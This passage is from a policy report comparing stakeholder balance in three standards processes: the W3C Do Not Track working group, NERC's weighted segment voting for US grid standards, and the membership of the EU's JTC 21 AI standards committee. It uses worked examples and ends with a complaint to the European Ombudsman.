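Fielding, an Adobe engineer who edited the format document, objected that the chairs had considered objections to the alliance's text but not to the June draft, whose definition of tracking Adobe thought new and too broad. In the memorandum, the chairs answered some criticism of the June draft, including the charge that it would make web content less diverse, but they spent far more space on the faults in the alliance's text. W3C's guidance is to favour the proposal that provokes the weakest objections, which wasn't much help because both proposals provoked strong ones.

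### Departures and closure

Mayer was the first prominent member to give up. He resigned in late July, complaining that the group had no definitive base text or credible timetable, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that Tene and Hughes run. Simpson (2013), of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, protested that the group was about to miss its July 31 deadline without formally deciding to extend it. Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence agencies.

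The advertising alliance withdrew on September 17, accusing Swire of rejecting its proposals "out of hand" and abandoning W3C procedure. Swire (2013) replied the same day that the group had spent months on the alliance's ideas and had used the same procedure before he became co-chair. But he saw no workable path to a standard that both sides would support. Some of the alliance's member associations stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. In June 2014 the alliance asked W3C to drop the project, Associations Now (2014) reported.

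The remaining members eventually agreed on what Do Not Track meant. In April 2016 their compliance document became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C looks for companies to implement a standard. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where the activity took place. Even when a user has asked not to be tracked, a company may collect data to limit how often someone sees an advertisement, to bill and audit, to protect security and to fix errors. The group reached agreement only after the alliance representing much of the advertising industry had left, and too few companies adopted the result.

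The format document was not widely adopted either. In its last two years, the group tried to adapt the signal to manage consent under European privacy law. The group's original charter ran only until July 2012, but W3C kept it open until January 17, 2019. W3C then closed it because, as Jia (2019) wrote in the closure notice, "adoption has not proceeded". It published both documents as Notes, which carry no endorsement from W3C members. Baycloud, a company that took part, blamed browser makers for not building the consent feature and advertisers for ignoring the signal in its blog post *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*.

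### Why the group failed

Swire and Mayer both came to think that the two sides were too far apart. By the summer of 2013 they were, but they had earlier shared some common ground. Justin Brookman, a privacy advocate who edited the compliance document, recalled a shared understanding that the signal would at least turn off targeted advertising. The two sides had argued about what data companies could still collect for other purposes. In June 2012, participants from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and Stanford proposed letting companies target groups of at least 1,024 people without identifying anyone in them. Advertisers were open to targeting groups, but they refused to give up cookies that identify individuals. Their interests always differed from the advocates', and the gap probably widened as more users sent the signal.

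Members also disagreed about facts. Wiley argued that hashing, which replaces an identifier with a scrambled code, would separate data from people's real identities. Mayer and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied that someone could still re-identify the data. Hashing a web address, for example, always produces the same code, so anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. The group could have asked outsiders to try to re-identify sample records, but Mayer complained that W3C had no way to make the two sides settle such questions.

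#### The incentive to stall

Advertising companies could keep tracking people for as long as there was no standard. In the example above, a year's delay is worth $12.5 million to a company when 25% of users send the signal, far more than the fee and the salaries of a few lawyers. A company that preferred no standard could get what it wanted by keeping the talks going, while advocates needed an agreement. Stalling was also easy. The group's list of issues grew to more than 240, and Mayer said it was trivial to reopen one that members had discussed for years.

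Mayer believed that advertising groups brought in as many people as possible more to block an agreement they disliked than to win votes. A quota might have reduced their numbers, but even a small minority can delay a group that works by consensus. A company that lost the argument could also ignore the standard if it was voluntary.

The evidence that the industry stalled on purpose comes mostly from its opponents. The alliance submitted a detailed text, and Swire described months of hard work together. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried less about consumer advocates than about rivals using the standard to gain an advantage. The alliance's 2014 request shows that by then it wanted no W3C standard, but not that it had joined to prevent one. This evidence falls short of the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

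#### Chairs and regulators

Tene and Hughes put much of the blame on unclear rules and weak chairs. Their interviews support the point about unclear rules, but stronger chairs might not have saved the standard. Swire's predecessor, Aleecia McDonald, mostly helped members talk to each other, but they didn't agree. Swire pushed for decisions, and people on both sides questioned his authority. In similar talks on privacy notices for mobile apps, a federal agency kept control of the draft, and the talks produced a finished code in 2013. But Tene and Hughes called that result modest and didn't know whether any company would adopt the code.

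The lack of a backstop authority, a public body able to impose a standard if the group failed, probably mattered more. Browser makers engaged seriously after the Federal Trade Commission's staff endorsed Do Not Track in December 2010, and the advertising alliance made its promise at an event held by the White House and the Commission. But officials had no binding rule ready if the talks collapsed, so advertisers only had to compare the June draft with carrying on as before. The European experience suggests that a general privacy law isn't enough, because European law required companies to have a legal basis for tracking but didn't require them to use the Do Not Track signal.

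### Fairness and acceptable risk

An AI standards committee could face the same divide between format and value. Vendors, employers and job applicants could probably agree on a common file format for reporting how many men and women a hiring system shortlists, but they would find it much harder to agree on which results are unfair.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A system that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified men and women alike, but it shortlists 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. To shortlist 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Even the best engineers couldn't build a system that satisfies both ideas of fairness here. Applicants might also argue that the measure of who is qualified is biased. Deciding what risk is acceptable is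 difficult in the same way. A test can estimate how many emergencies a hospital's triage system will miss, but it can't determine how many the hospital should tolerate.

A committee could copy the W3C engineers and let each vendor declare which definition of fairness it follows. Buyers could then compare systems more easily, but a vendor could choose whichever definition its product already met.

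Support for an AI standard could also disappear once the burden of meeting it becomes clear. Vendors might accept a bias test when they expect 1% of their systems to fail, then dispute its definitions when half fail in a trial. A committee could reduce this risk by running the trial before anyone commits to a pass mark.

Whether vendors gain from stalling depends on what happens while there is no standard. If hospitals refuse to buy untested triage systems, vendors need a test to make sales, so they have a reason to finish it. If hospitals buy the systems anyway, or if a law's obligations don't apply until the standard is ready, each month of delay saves vendors money. European AI standards have also run late, even though a law backs them.

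## Weighted voting on electric grid standards

The Do Not Track standard was voluntary, and no public authority could replace it when the talks failed. A private organisation writes American electric grid standards through a balanced ballot, but companies that break them face fines, and a federal regulator can order a new standard when one is missing. These standards are therefore a better guide than most private standards to what might happen if a law made an AI standard compulsory.

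### Section 215

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory rules by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce standards for the high-voltage grid. In 2006 FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that had grown out of the industry's voluntary arrangements.

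Section 215, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), makes balance a condition of NERC's certification. NERC must be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, give stakeholders fair representation in choosing its directors, and ensure "balanced decisionmaking in any ERO committee", where ERO means the certified organisation. Another clause requires a balance of interests in developing standards. Like the Federal Advisory Committee Act, section 215 doesn't define balance numerically.

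A draft standard normally needs three approvals. Stakeholders vote on it, NERC's independent board of trustees adopts it, and FERC decides whether it is in the public interest. FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to submit one on a specific matter. But *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* reports that FERC has accepted it can't prescribe a standard's exact content, and warns FERC against taking so much control that it marginalises the self-regulatory model. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2025) describes NERC as a crucial example of industry-led governance that scholars and policymakers have mostly ignored.

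NERC held ANSI accreditation until November 2023. It gave this up to gain flexibility, but kept most of the ANSI-style voting rules.

### Ten segments and a two-thirds vote

NERC sorts voters into ten interest categories, which it calls segments. Registered voters can join the ballot pool for each draft during the first 30 days of a 45-day comment period, and the pool votes in the last ten days. Under the current rules, a draft passes if at least 75% of the pool responds and the weighted vote reaches two-thirds, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process.

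To calculate the weighted vote, NERC first finds the share of yes votes in each segment, ignoring abstentions and no votes without comments. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of 1. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 per counted vote, so one with three votes has a weight of 0.3. NERC then multiplies each segment's yes share by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight of the segments that voted.

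In the invented ballot below, everyone who votes no adds a comment, and enough of the pool responds.

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Yes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 90 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Load-serving utilities | 64 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Utilities dependent on others' lines | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Generators | 15 | 35 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
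| Brokers and marketers | 12 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small customers | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Government bodies | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **95** | **6.5** | **4.2** |

On a simple count, 68% of voters are in favour, which would satisfy even a two-thirds rule. The weighted vote is 4.2 divided by 6.5, or 64.6%, so the standard fails.

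The 100 transmission owners together have the same weight as the ten utilities that depend on other companies' lines, so each of those utilities has ten times the voting power of a transmission owner. Six of the utilities voted no, and if two of them had switched, the standard would have passed with 67.7%. The segment for large customers was empty. If four of them had voted yes, the result would have been exactly two-thirds, which is enough to pass.

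The reduced weight for small segments ensures that a single small customer could not have as much power as 100 transmission owners. But it also means that a segment has almost no effect on the result when few of its members vote. The arithmetic isn't easy to follow. In one illustration, NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) gives the same result as both 68.6%, which is correct, and 67.7%.

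### How far the segments represent the public

A draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) provides that no two interest categories may dominate the process and that no single category may defeat a proposal. The formula does this well when all ten segments turn out in full, because each then has 10% of the weight. Even a standard that three segments unanimously opposed could still receive 70% of the weighted vote.

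Actual turnout is much more lopsided. NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* records a vote on a version of the standard for protecting grid sites from physical attack. The proposal got 147 of 255 counted votes, or 58%, and failed with a weighted vote of 60.75%. Transmission owners, load-serving utilities, generators and marketers cast 230 of the 255 votes. The large-customer group cast no votes that counted, and the small-customer and government groups cast one each.

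Weighting reduced those four segments' share from 90% of the votes to 62.5% of the total weight, which was still enough to defeat any standard. If about 54% of the voters in each of the four segments had opposed the standard, it would have failed even with unanimous support from everyone else. The small customer and the government body together had 3% of the weight.

The segments also classify companies by what they do rather than by who owns them, so a large utility that owns transmission lines, delivers power to households, runs power stations and trades electricity can vote once in each of four segments. In a 2025 NERC survey, some respondents complained that such utilities can dominate the ballot. The four segments would far exceed ANSI's one-third limit if they were counted as one interest, that of the power companies.

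They don't necessarily vote the same way, though. Transmission owners may want generators to pay for keeping the grid stable, and generators may want the opposite. In the physical security ballot, support ranged only from 52% to 61% across the four segments, so there was much more disagreement within segments than between them. A single utility sometimes casts conflicting votes in different segments.

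Low turnout among customers is a lasting problem. The white paper describes both customer segments as "chronically undersubscribed", and four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight. The number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Olson's argument about large groups would predict much of this, since a household gains very little from studying a voltage standard.

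It is also doubtful whether a large customer can represent households, though both want reliable power at a reasonable price. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) shows that the large customers' representatives on its main technical committee come from Google and the oil company Occidental. The small customers' representative comes from New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, a state office that argues for consumers in utility cases.

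Data centres can destabilise the grid, which has complicated Google's position. Since 2022, NERC has analysed many events in which computing facilities stopped drawing power, which operators' planning studies had not predicted. If NERC wrote a rule on how data centres must behave during a disturbance, Google would have nearly the same interest as a regulated company, but its seat would still be labelled as a customer's.

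FERC's review probably protects the public more than the public's share of the vote does. But the review comes at the end, after the companies have had most of the influence over the text.

### Years of drafts and ballots

In its 2006 order on certification, FERC accepted that an ANSI-style process would ensure openness and balance, but said it was "concerned about the time it may take" to develop a standard that way.

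A volunteer team publishes a draft, answers the comments in writing, revises the text and holds another ballot, a process NERC now compares to the shampoo instructions "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". The white paper reports that standards have needed more rounds over time, but it doesn't give a failure rate for first ballots. Replacing a team member who resigns can take two to three months.

Some of the delay arises because the standards are compulsory. Companies read each sentence with an auditor in mind, and drafts have repeatedly failed over compliance worries. NERC also found that some people vote no because they haven't read the proposal, a problem that a weighted formula can do little to fix.

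In 2023 NERC shortened some of the later comment periods and allowed teams to skip the final ballot when a draft already had at least 85% support. FERC approved the changes but remained concerned about speed and asked for a report after 18 months. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) estimated that the shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects combined, and skipping a final ballot another ten.

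Meanwhile, the committee that oversees the process became more cautious. Proposals for new projects can go out for informal comment, or for formal comment, which requires a written answer to every submission. Before the changes, the committee chose the slower formal route for 19% of the proposals recommended for informal comment. Afterwards it did so for 83%, giving up a potential saving of about 105 working days. NERC had too little data to identify trends with much confidence because projects took longer than the period it studied.

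The slow process might be worth it if it produced better standards. NERC maintains that it does, and notes that few of its standards are challenged after it submits them for regulatory approval. By comparison, half of the EPA's negotiated rules ended up in court. But NERC is assessing its own work, and companies that can keep voting down a draft until they are comfortable with it should have less reason to fight the final version. So the small number of challenges is better evidence that the industry accepts the standards than that the standards are sound.

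### The solar, wind and battery ballots of 2024

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the form the grid uses. When a fault such as a short circuit disturbs the voltage, an inverter may shut down to protect itself. If many shut down at once, the grid loses generation just when it needs it. "Ride-through" means staying connected and operating as specified during such a disturbance.

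In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards that would close the gaps in its rules for these plants. The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, was due by November 4, 2024. NERC had started its project on the subject in 2020, but the draft failed several ballots.

Before the August 2024 vote, NERC's *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024) warned members of the ballot pool that this would be the last ballot under the ordinary procedure and the board might act later that month. The draft standard still received only 52.89%, as NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024) records. A related standard on analysing and correcting poor performance at inverter-based plants, voted on over the same ten days, passed with 76.11%.

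The board then invoked Section 321 of NERC's rules, which had existed for more than a decade but had never been used. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered* explains that the section lets the board take special action when a ballot pool has failed to approve a standard that addresses a specific matter in a government directive. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* cites the repeated failures and the approaching deadline as reasons for the decision.

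The board approved PRC-029-1 on October 8, according to Stradford (2024), writing for the consultancy TRC. That was less than two months after the failed ballot and four weeks before the deadline. FERC (2025) approved it the following July, 21 months after ordering the work. The board also used Section 321 in 2024 for a standard on keeping power plants running in cold weather.

### What a backstop does to a vote

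A backstop authority changes what members gain by voting no. Suppose a draft standard would cost a generating company $10 million. If rejecting it meant having no standard, the company would save the whole amount, and only concern for reliability or its reputation would lead it to vote yes.

Suppose a regulator may respond to a failed ballot by securing a stricter standard that would cost the company $14 million. Voting yes, at $10 million, is cheaper only if the company thinks the chance of this is above about 71%. If each year without a standard saves the company $2 million, and the stricter one takes two years longer to arrive, the delay saves $4 million. The company then gains nothing by voting yes, even if it is certain the regulator will act.

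The threat's effect also depends on what the board would adopt if members voted no. If it would adopt the draft they had rejected, a company would lose nothing by voting no and might win a concession. This may explain why NERC's warning had so little visible effect in August 2024, since members had no obvious reason to expect something harsher than the draft. Some may also have sincerely believed that the draft was technically wrong, in which case a threat shouldn't have changed their votes. A single company among hundreds may not think about its influence on the result at all.

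As in negotiated rulemaking, a strict fallback can also make the members it favours less willing to compromise. A fallback encourages agreement most when each side expects to do worse under it than under an agreement, which is hard for a regulator to arrange if everyone can predict its decision.

Someone also has to be able to write a replacement standard. The European Commission can write its own specifications when a standards body fails to deliver, but FERC relies on NERC to write the standards. NERC's board could act within weeks in 2024 because the ordinary process had already produced a draft and a long record of objections to it.

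The ride-through standard was finished on time mostly because of the board's backstop power, Section 321. Years of balanced balloting had not produced an approved text, and the board met the deadline soon after it stepped in. Balloting can work, since a related standard passed in the same ten days and the board had gone a long time without needing Section 321. But FERC could order standards throughout that period, so even the successful ballots don't show what balance would achieve alone. The balanced process may have contributed more to the standard's content, because it gave engineers from different kinds of company several chances to find mistakes. Testing that would require comparing the drafts with how plants later performed in real disturbances.

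### The reform of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 NERC's board set up a task force to redesign the process. None of its 13 members represented customers. Ten came from utilities, generating companies and grid operators, two were NERC trustees, and one was a nonvoting FERC official.

The task force's July white paper offered several options. One was to abolish the ballot and have NERC publish drafts for comment, much as a federal agency does. Another was to have AI write the first draft of a standard and a panel of experts correct it. Many survey respondents wanted to keep both the ballot and the two-thirds threshold.

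A third option was to replace the large ballot pools with a standing body of 22 people, two from each of 11 sectors. A company and its affiliates could belong to only one sector, so a large utility could no longer vote in four categories. Representatives would have to consult their sector and publish reasons for their votes.

This could give customers more influence even though far fewer people would vote. The task force had not yet decided how to weight the sectors, but with equal weights, customers' two representatives would have 9% of the vote, compared with less than 2% for all customers in the physical security ballot. However, the plan merged large and small customers into one sector, so the same two people would have to represent both data centre operators and households.

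The board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026. *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a twice-yearly review to decide which standards to write first, pools of experts, a simpler ballot and faster routes for urgent projects. NAES, a power plant services company, says the new voting body will have about 24 members and reports that utilities worry about the quality of the standards and their own chance to participate. NERC took informal comments on the necessary rule changes from May 18 to June 17. FERC must approve such changes, and under the existing rules any revision of the voting manual also needs two-thirds support from the ballot body that the reform would replace.

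The faster routes could shift power from the voters to the board. Under the July 2025 plan, a standard that responds to a FERC order or an urgent board initiative would go through a single advisory ballot, and the board would then decide whether to adopt it. The board's last resort in 2024 would become the normal procedure for the most urgent standards.

WIRAB (2026), which advises NERC and FERC on behalf of western states and provinces, supported modernisation but cautioned that "procedural efficiency is not itself a reliability outcome". It wanted NERC to use the faster routes sparingly, leave enough time for technical review, and judge the reform by how well the resulting standards work.

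NERC has already acted on data centres without waiting for a new standard. In April 2026 its board approved an alert telling transmission owners and grid operators to improve how they model, test and monitor large computing facilities. An alert doesn't need a ballot. Companies have to report what they have done in response, but the alert doesn't bind them as a standard would.

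## Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much or how to test for it. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

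Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, is writing these standards. Two private standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, set it up in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for AI standards in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025. American grid standards are also backed by law, but NERC counts votes by interest, while CEN and CENELEC count them by country.

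### How a draft becomes a standard

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Someone who wants to work on the AI standards usually joins a national body, pays its fee and asks for a place in its delegation. Each country's "mirror committee" follows the work of JTC 21 and agrees on a national position.

Volunteer experts write the drafts in working groups. They speak for themselves and their employers rather than their countries, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so a company with an internal policy on the subject can offer it as the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that such companies "can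 set the frame".

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and then hold a formal vote. If they adopt it, the European Commission assesses it and decides whether to cite it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote.

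A group representing job applicants could therefore argue for a strict bias test in a working group, in a national mirror committee or during the public comment period. Only the mirror committee would give it a say in how a country votes.

Industry is heavily represented in the mirror committees whose membership is public. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. The Dutch committee included more branches of Philips, the electronics company, than civil society organisations.

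Voting by country can magnify an advantage like this. Suppose 20 countries each have a mirror committee with 12 industry members and eight others. Industry would have 60% of the seats, but if every committee decided by majority, it could control all 20 national votes. In practice the committees work by consensus, so eight determined opponents could stop industry from controlling a country's vote, but only if they took part. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote anything.

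A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM appear on both the French and British membership lists. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen experts from different countries defend comments by the company that employed them. These accounts come from a small set of interviews, some of them anonymous, but the membership lists show that a company can take part through more than one country.

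Microsoft employees have regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the mirror committee agreed, so this doesn't give Microsoft three votes, but it does give its employees a good deal of informal influence, for instance over how firmly they put an objection. In February 2024, Ireland's standards body held a full meeting of JTC 21 in Microsoft's Dublin office. European Commission officials pointed out in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the national host chooses the venue and that the next meeting took place at a university in Bath.

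### Representation without a quota

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate appropriate representation and effective participation of the groups a standard affects. It mentions small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in particular. Article 40 of the AI Act calls for a balanced representation of interests. Neither law sets a quota of seats or votes for any group.

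The Commission's request adds a duty for CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation of the relevant stakeholders". It also stresses the need for expertise in fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Like an American standards body that has to document its outreach calls, CEN and CENELEC could apparently meet the reporting duty by describing their efforts, regardless of who took part.

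When EU officials have changed the rules for the sake of balance, they have sometimes meant balance between countries. The European Commission (2023) said an amendment to the 2012 regulation gave member states' national bodies a stronger role to ensure balanced decision-making. That may limit the influence of foreign companies that belong directly to a standards body, but it does much less to limit a company that works through several national bodies at once.

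The list of interests in the 2012 regulation also predates the AI Act. Most European product laws deal with physical hazards, and lawmakers can often set the limits themselves. The law on recreational boats, for example, specifies maximum noise in decibels. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that the AI Act instead leaves political choices about fundamental rights to the standards bodies. The four listed interests were unlikely to cover everyone affected by those choices. A trade union might represent job applicants, but nobody has to represent people who are refused a loan by a bank's software or misidentified by a camera. Galvagna recommended adding more kinds of organisation to the list and paying for them to participate.

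### Two counts of the membership

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for. Anyone who wants to know how many members come from industry has had to estimate.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from sources such as conference programmes. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) were in none of these groups.

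A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on March 14, 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the European Commission |
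|---|---|---|
| Who counted | A critic of corporate lobbying | A task group inside JTC 21, chaired by a trade union representative |
| Source | LinkedIn and other public web pages | Answers from the experts themselves |
| Sample | 143 people | Not stated |
| Response rate | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Consultants | Counted with companies in the 55% | Not stated, though some may be "independents" |
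| Result | 55% corporate or consultancy | More than half from outside industry |

The treatment of consultants might explain the whole disagreement. Of the 143 people, 78 come from companies and consultancies, which leaves 65, or 45%. If all 65 belong to the Commission's four groups, reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants as independents would raise the total to 72, just over half, and reclassifying all 24 would raise the share to 62%. But if none of the 29 unclassified people belong to those groups, reclassifying every consultant would bring the share to only 42%.

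A self-employed consultant could truthfully tick "independent" even if a technology company paid for the work, but ANSI would put that person in the company's interest category. Consultants on JTC 21 don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire them to gain a voice in countries where the companies have no office.

The questionnaire could also show a majority that doesn't exist in the committee if some groups answered at higher rates than others. In a hypothetical committee of 300 experts, 180 are from industry. If 30% of the industry experts and half of the others answer, there are 54 replies from industry and 60 from everyone else. The others are 40% of the committee but 53% of the replies. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

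Consultants may be easier to find in a LinkedIn search because they have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a difference between groups. It also couldn't confirm every person's membership, and its sample was incomplete, since the European Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts.

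The Commission described the balance differently in that January reply, acknowledging that "industry still represents the majority of participants". Some of the change since may be real, because the committee seems to have grown quickly. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries in May 2025, plus over 1,000 people in the mirror committees. The figure of 300 probably covers the whole committee and not the Stavanger meeting, since ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that just over 160 people attended. A new classification could explain the change equally well.

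Neither count separates the members that develop AI from those that use it, as ANSI would, so neither is enough to tell whether JTC 21 meets an American balance rule. The 54 corporate members are 38% of those Corporate Europe Observatory found, which is above ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards if they all share one interest. But they work in fields as different as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and a medical company that buys an AI model may want much stricter documentation than the developer wants to give.

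The counts also can't distinguish someone who edits a draft for two years from someone who logs in once, or show whose arguments changed the text.

### Four organisations with money and no vote

The EU pays one European organisation to represent each of the four interests in the 2012 regulation. These organisations may take part in JTC 21 but can't vote on its standards. The table shows their average yearly grants, as reported by the European Commission. The grants cover all of their standards work, not just AI.

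| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussion |
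| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

This money partly solves the problem Olson described, since consumers don't each have to decide whether to pay for a representative. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the funding is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends and still be far too small to pay for attending the others. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described attending meetings and compiling feedback as a full-time job.

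SBS has the most useful post of the four. Its working group is responsible for some of the main standards the Commission requested, and a working group's leader normally has a large say in when it has reached consensus. But small firms that sell AI will have to meet these standards too. Compared with Microsoft, they may want rules that are clearer and cheaper to follow, but not stricter, so the post doesn't necessarily give consumers or workers more influence.

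Small firms also struggle to be heard in their own countries. SBS (2024) cites a report in which more than 65% of them named difficulty influencing standards work as a primary barrier to taking part. SBS wants them to have more weight in the national committees because countries form their positions there.

Other groups attend without this guaranteed access. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, as attending the November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. SaferAI, a non-profit, sent people as part of national delegations, which gives civil society a way to influence a vote. The Commission says JTC 21 clearly has more groups representing society than committees for other product safety laws do. If so, JTC 21 is a partial exception to Baron and colleagues' finding that public funding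 has rarely produced much participation.

#### What keeps people out

Most of the experts Galvagna consulted said civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation. They mentioned the time it takes, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. Galvagna spoke to only a few people, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. At a workshop for civil society groups, few participants felt confident enough to contribute actively because they knew little about European standards or AI.

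Later accounts describe similar barriers. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. The Commission, which has less reason to exaggerate, told the Ombudsman that the four funded organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of awareness and skills. These barriers are well documented, but nobody has measured how many people they keep away.

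Some of the text also comes from international committees that are even harder to join. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory could find a named editor for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors represented companies. The four funded organisations have no automatic right to take part at the international level. When such a text reaches JTC 21, they may have to argue to change wording that companies have already settled elsewhere.

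#### Whether they changed anything

Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Neither the Observatory's report nor the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman identifies a clause that any of the four funded organisations added, removed or rewrote. Outsiders can't easily check for such changes because working documents are confidential.

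One dispute over content is fairly well documented. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert active in both international and European standardisation recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

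The objection was that 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a vendor finds that its hiring software ranks older applicants unfairly low. If the vendor considers only the risk to itself, it can weigh the cost of a repair against the chance of a lawsuit and perhaps do nothing, whereas if it has to consider the risk to people's rights, the harm to the applicants counts even when none of them would sue.

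JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the international standard line by line, following it where they could and departing from it where the Act required, rather than simply adopt it. The Commission separately concluded that 42001 was unsuitable. This suggests that large technology companies don't always get what they want from the committee, but there is no sign that the funded organisations decided the matter. The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard probably mattered more, since the companies would have had little use for an uncited one.

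The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at ISO and IEC. As with Do Not Track, there was a plausible motive for delay, but it is hard to prove that anyone delayed the work deliberately.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for documents showing the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. On July 16, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions but can't order them to do anything. It wanted the Commission to:

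- publish the affiliations of the experts;
- make consultants disclose their clients;
- open minutes and working documents to the public;
- improve the balance of interests.

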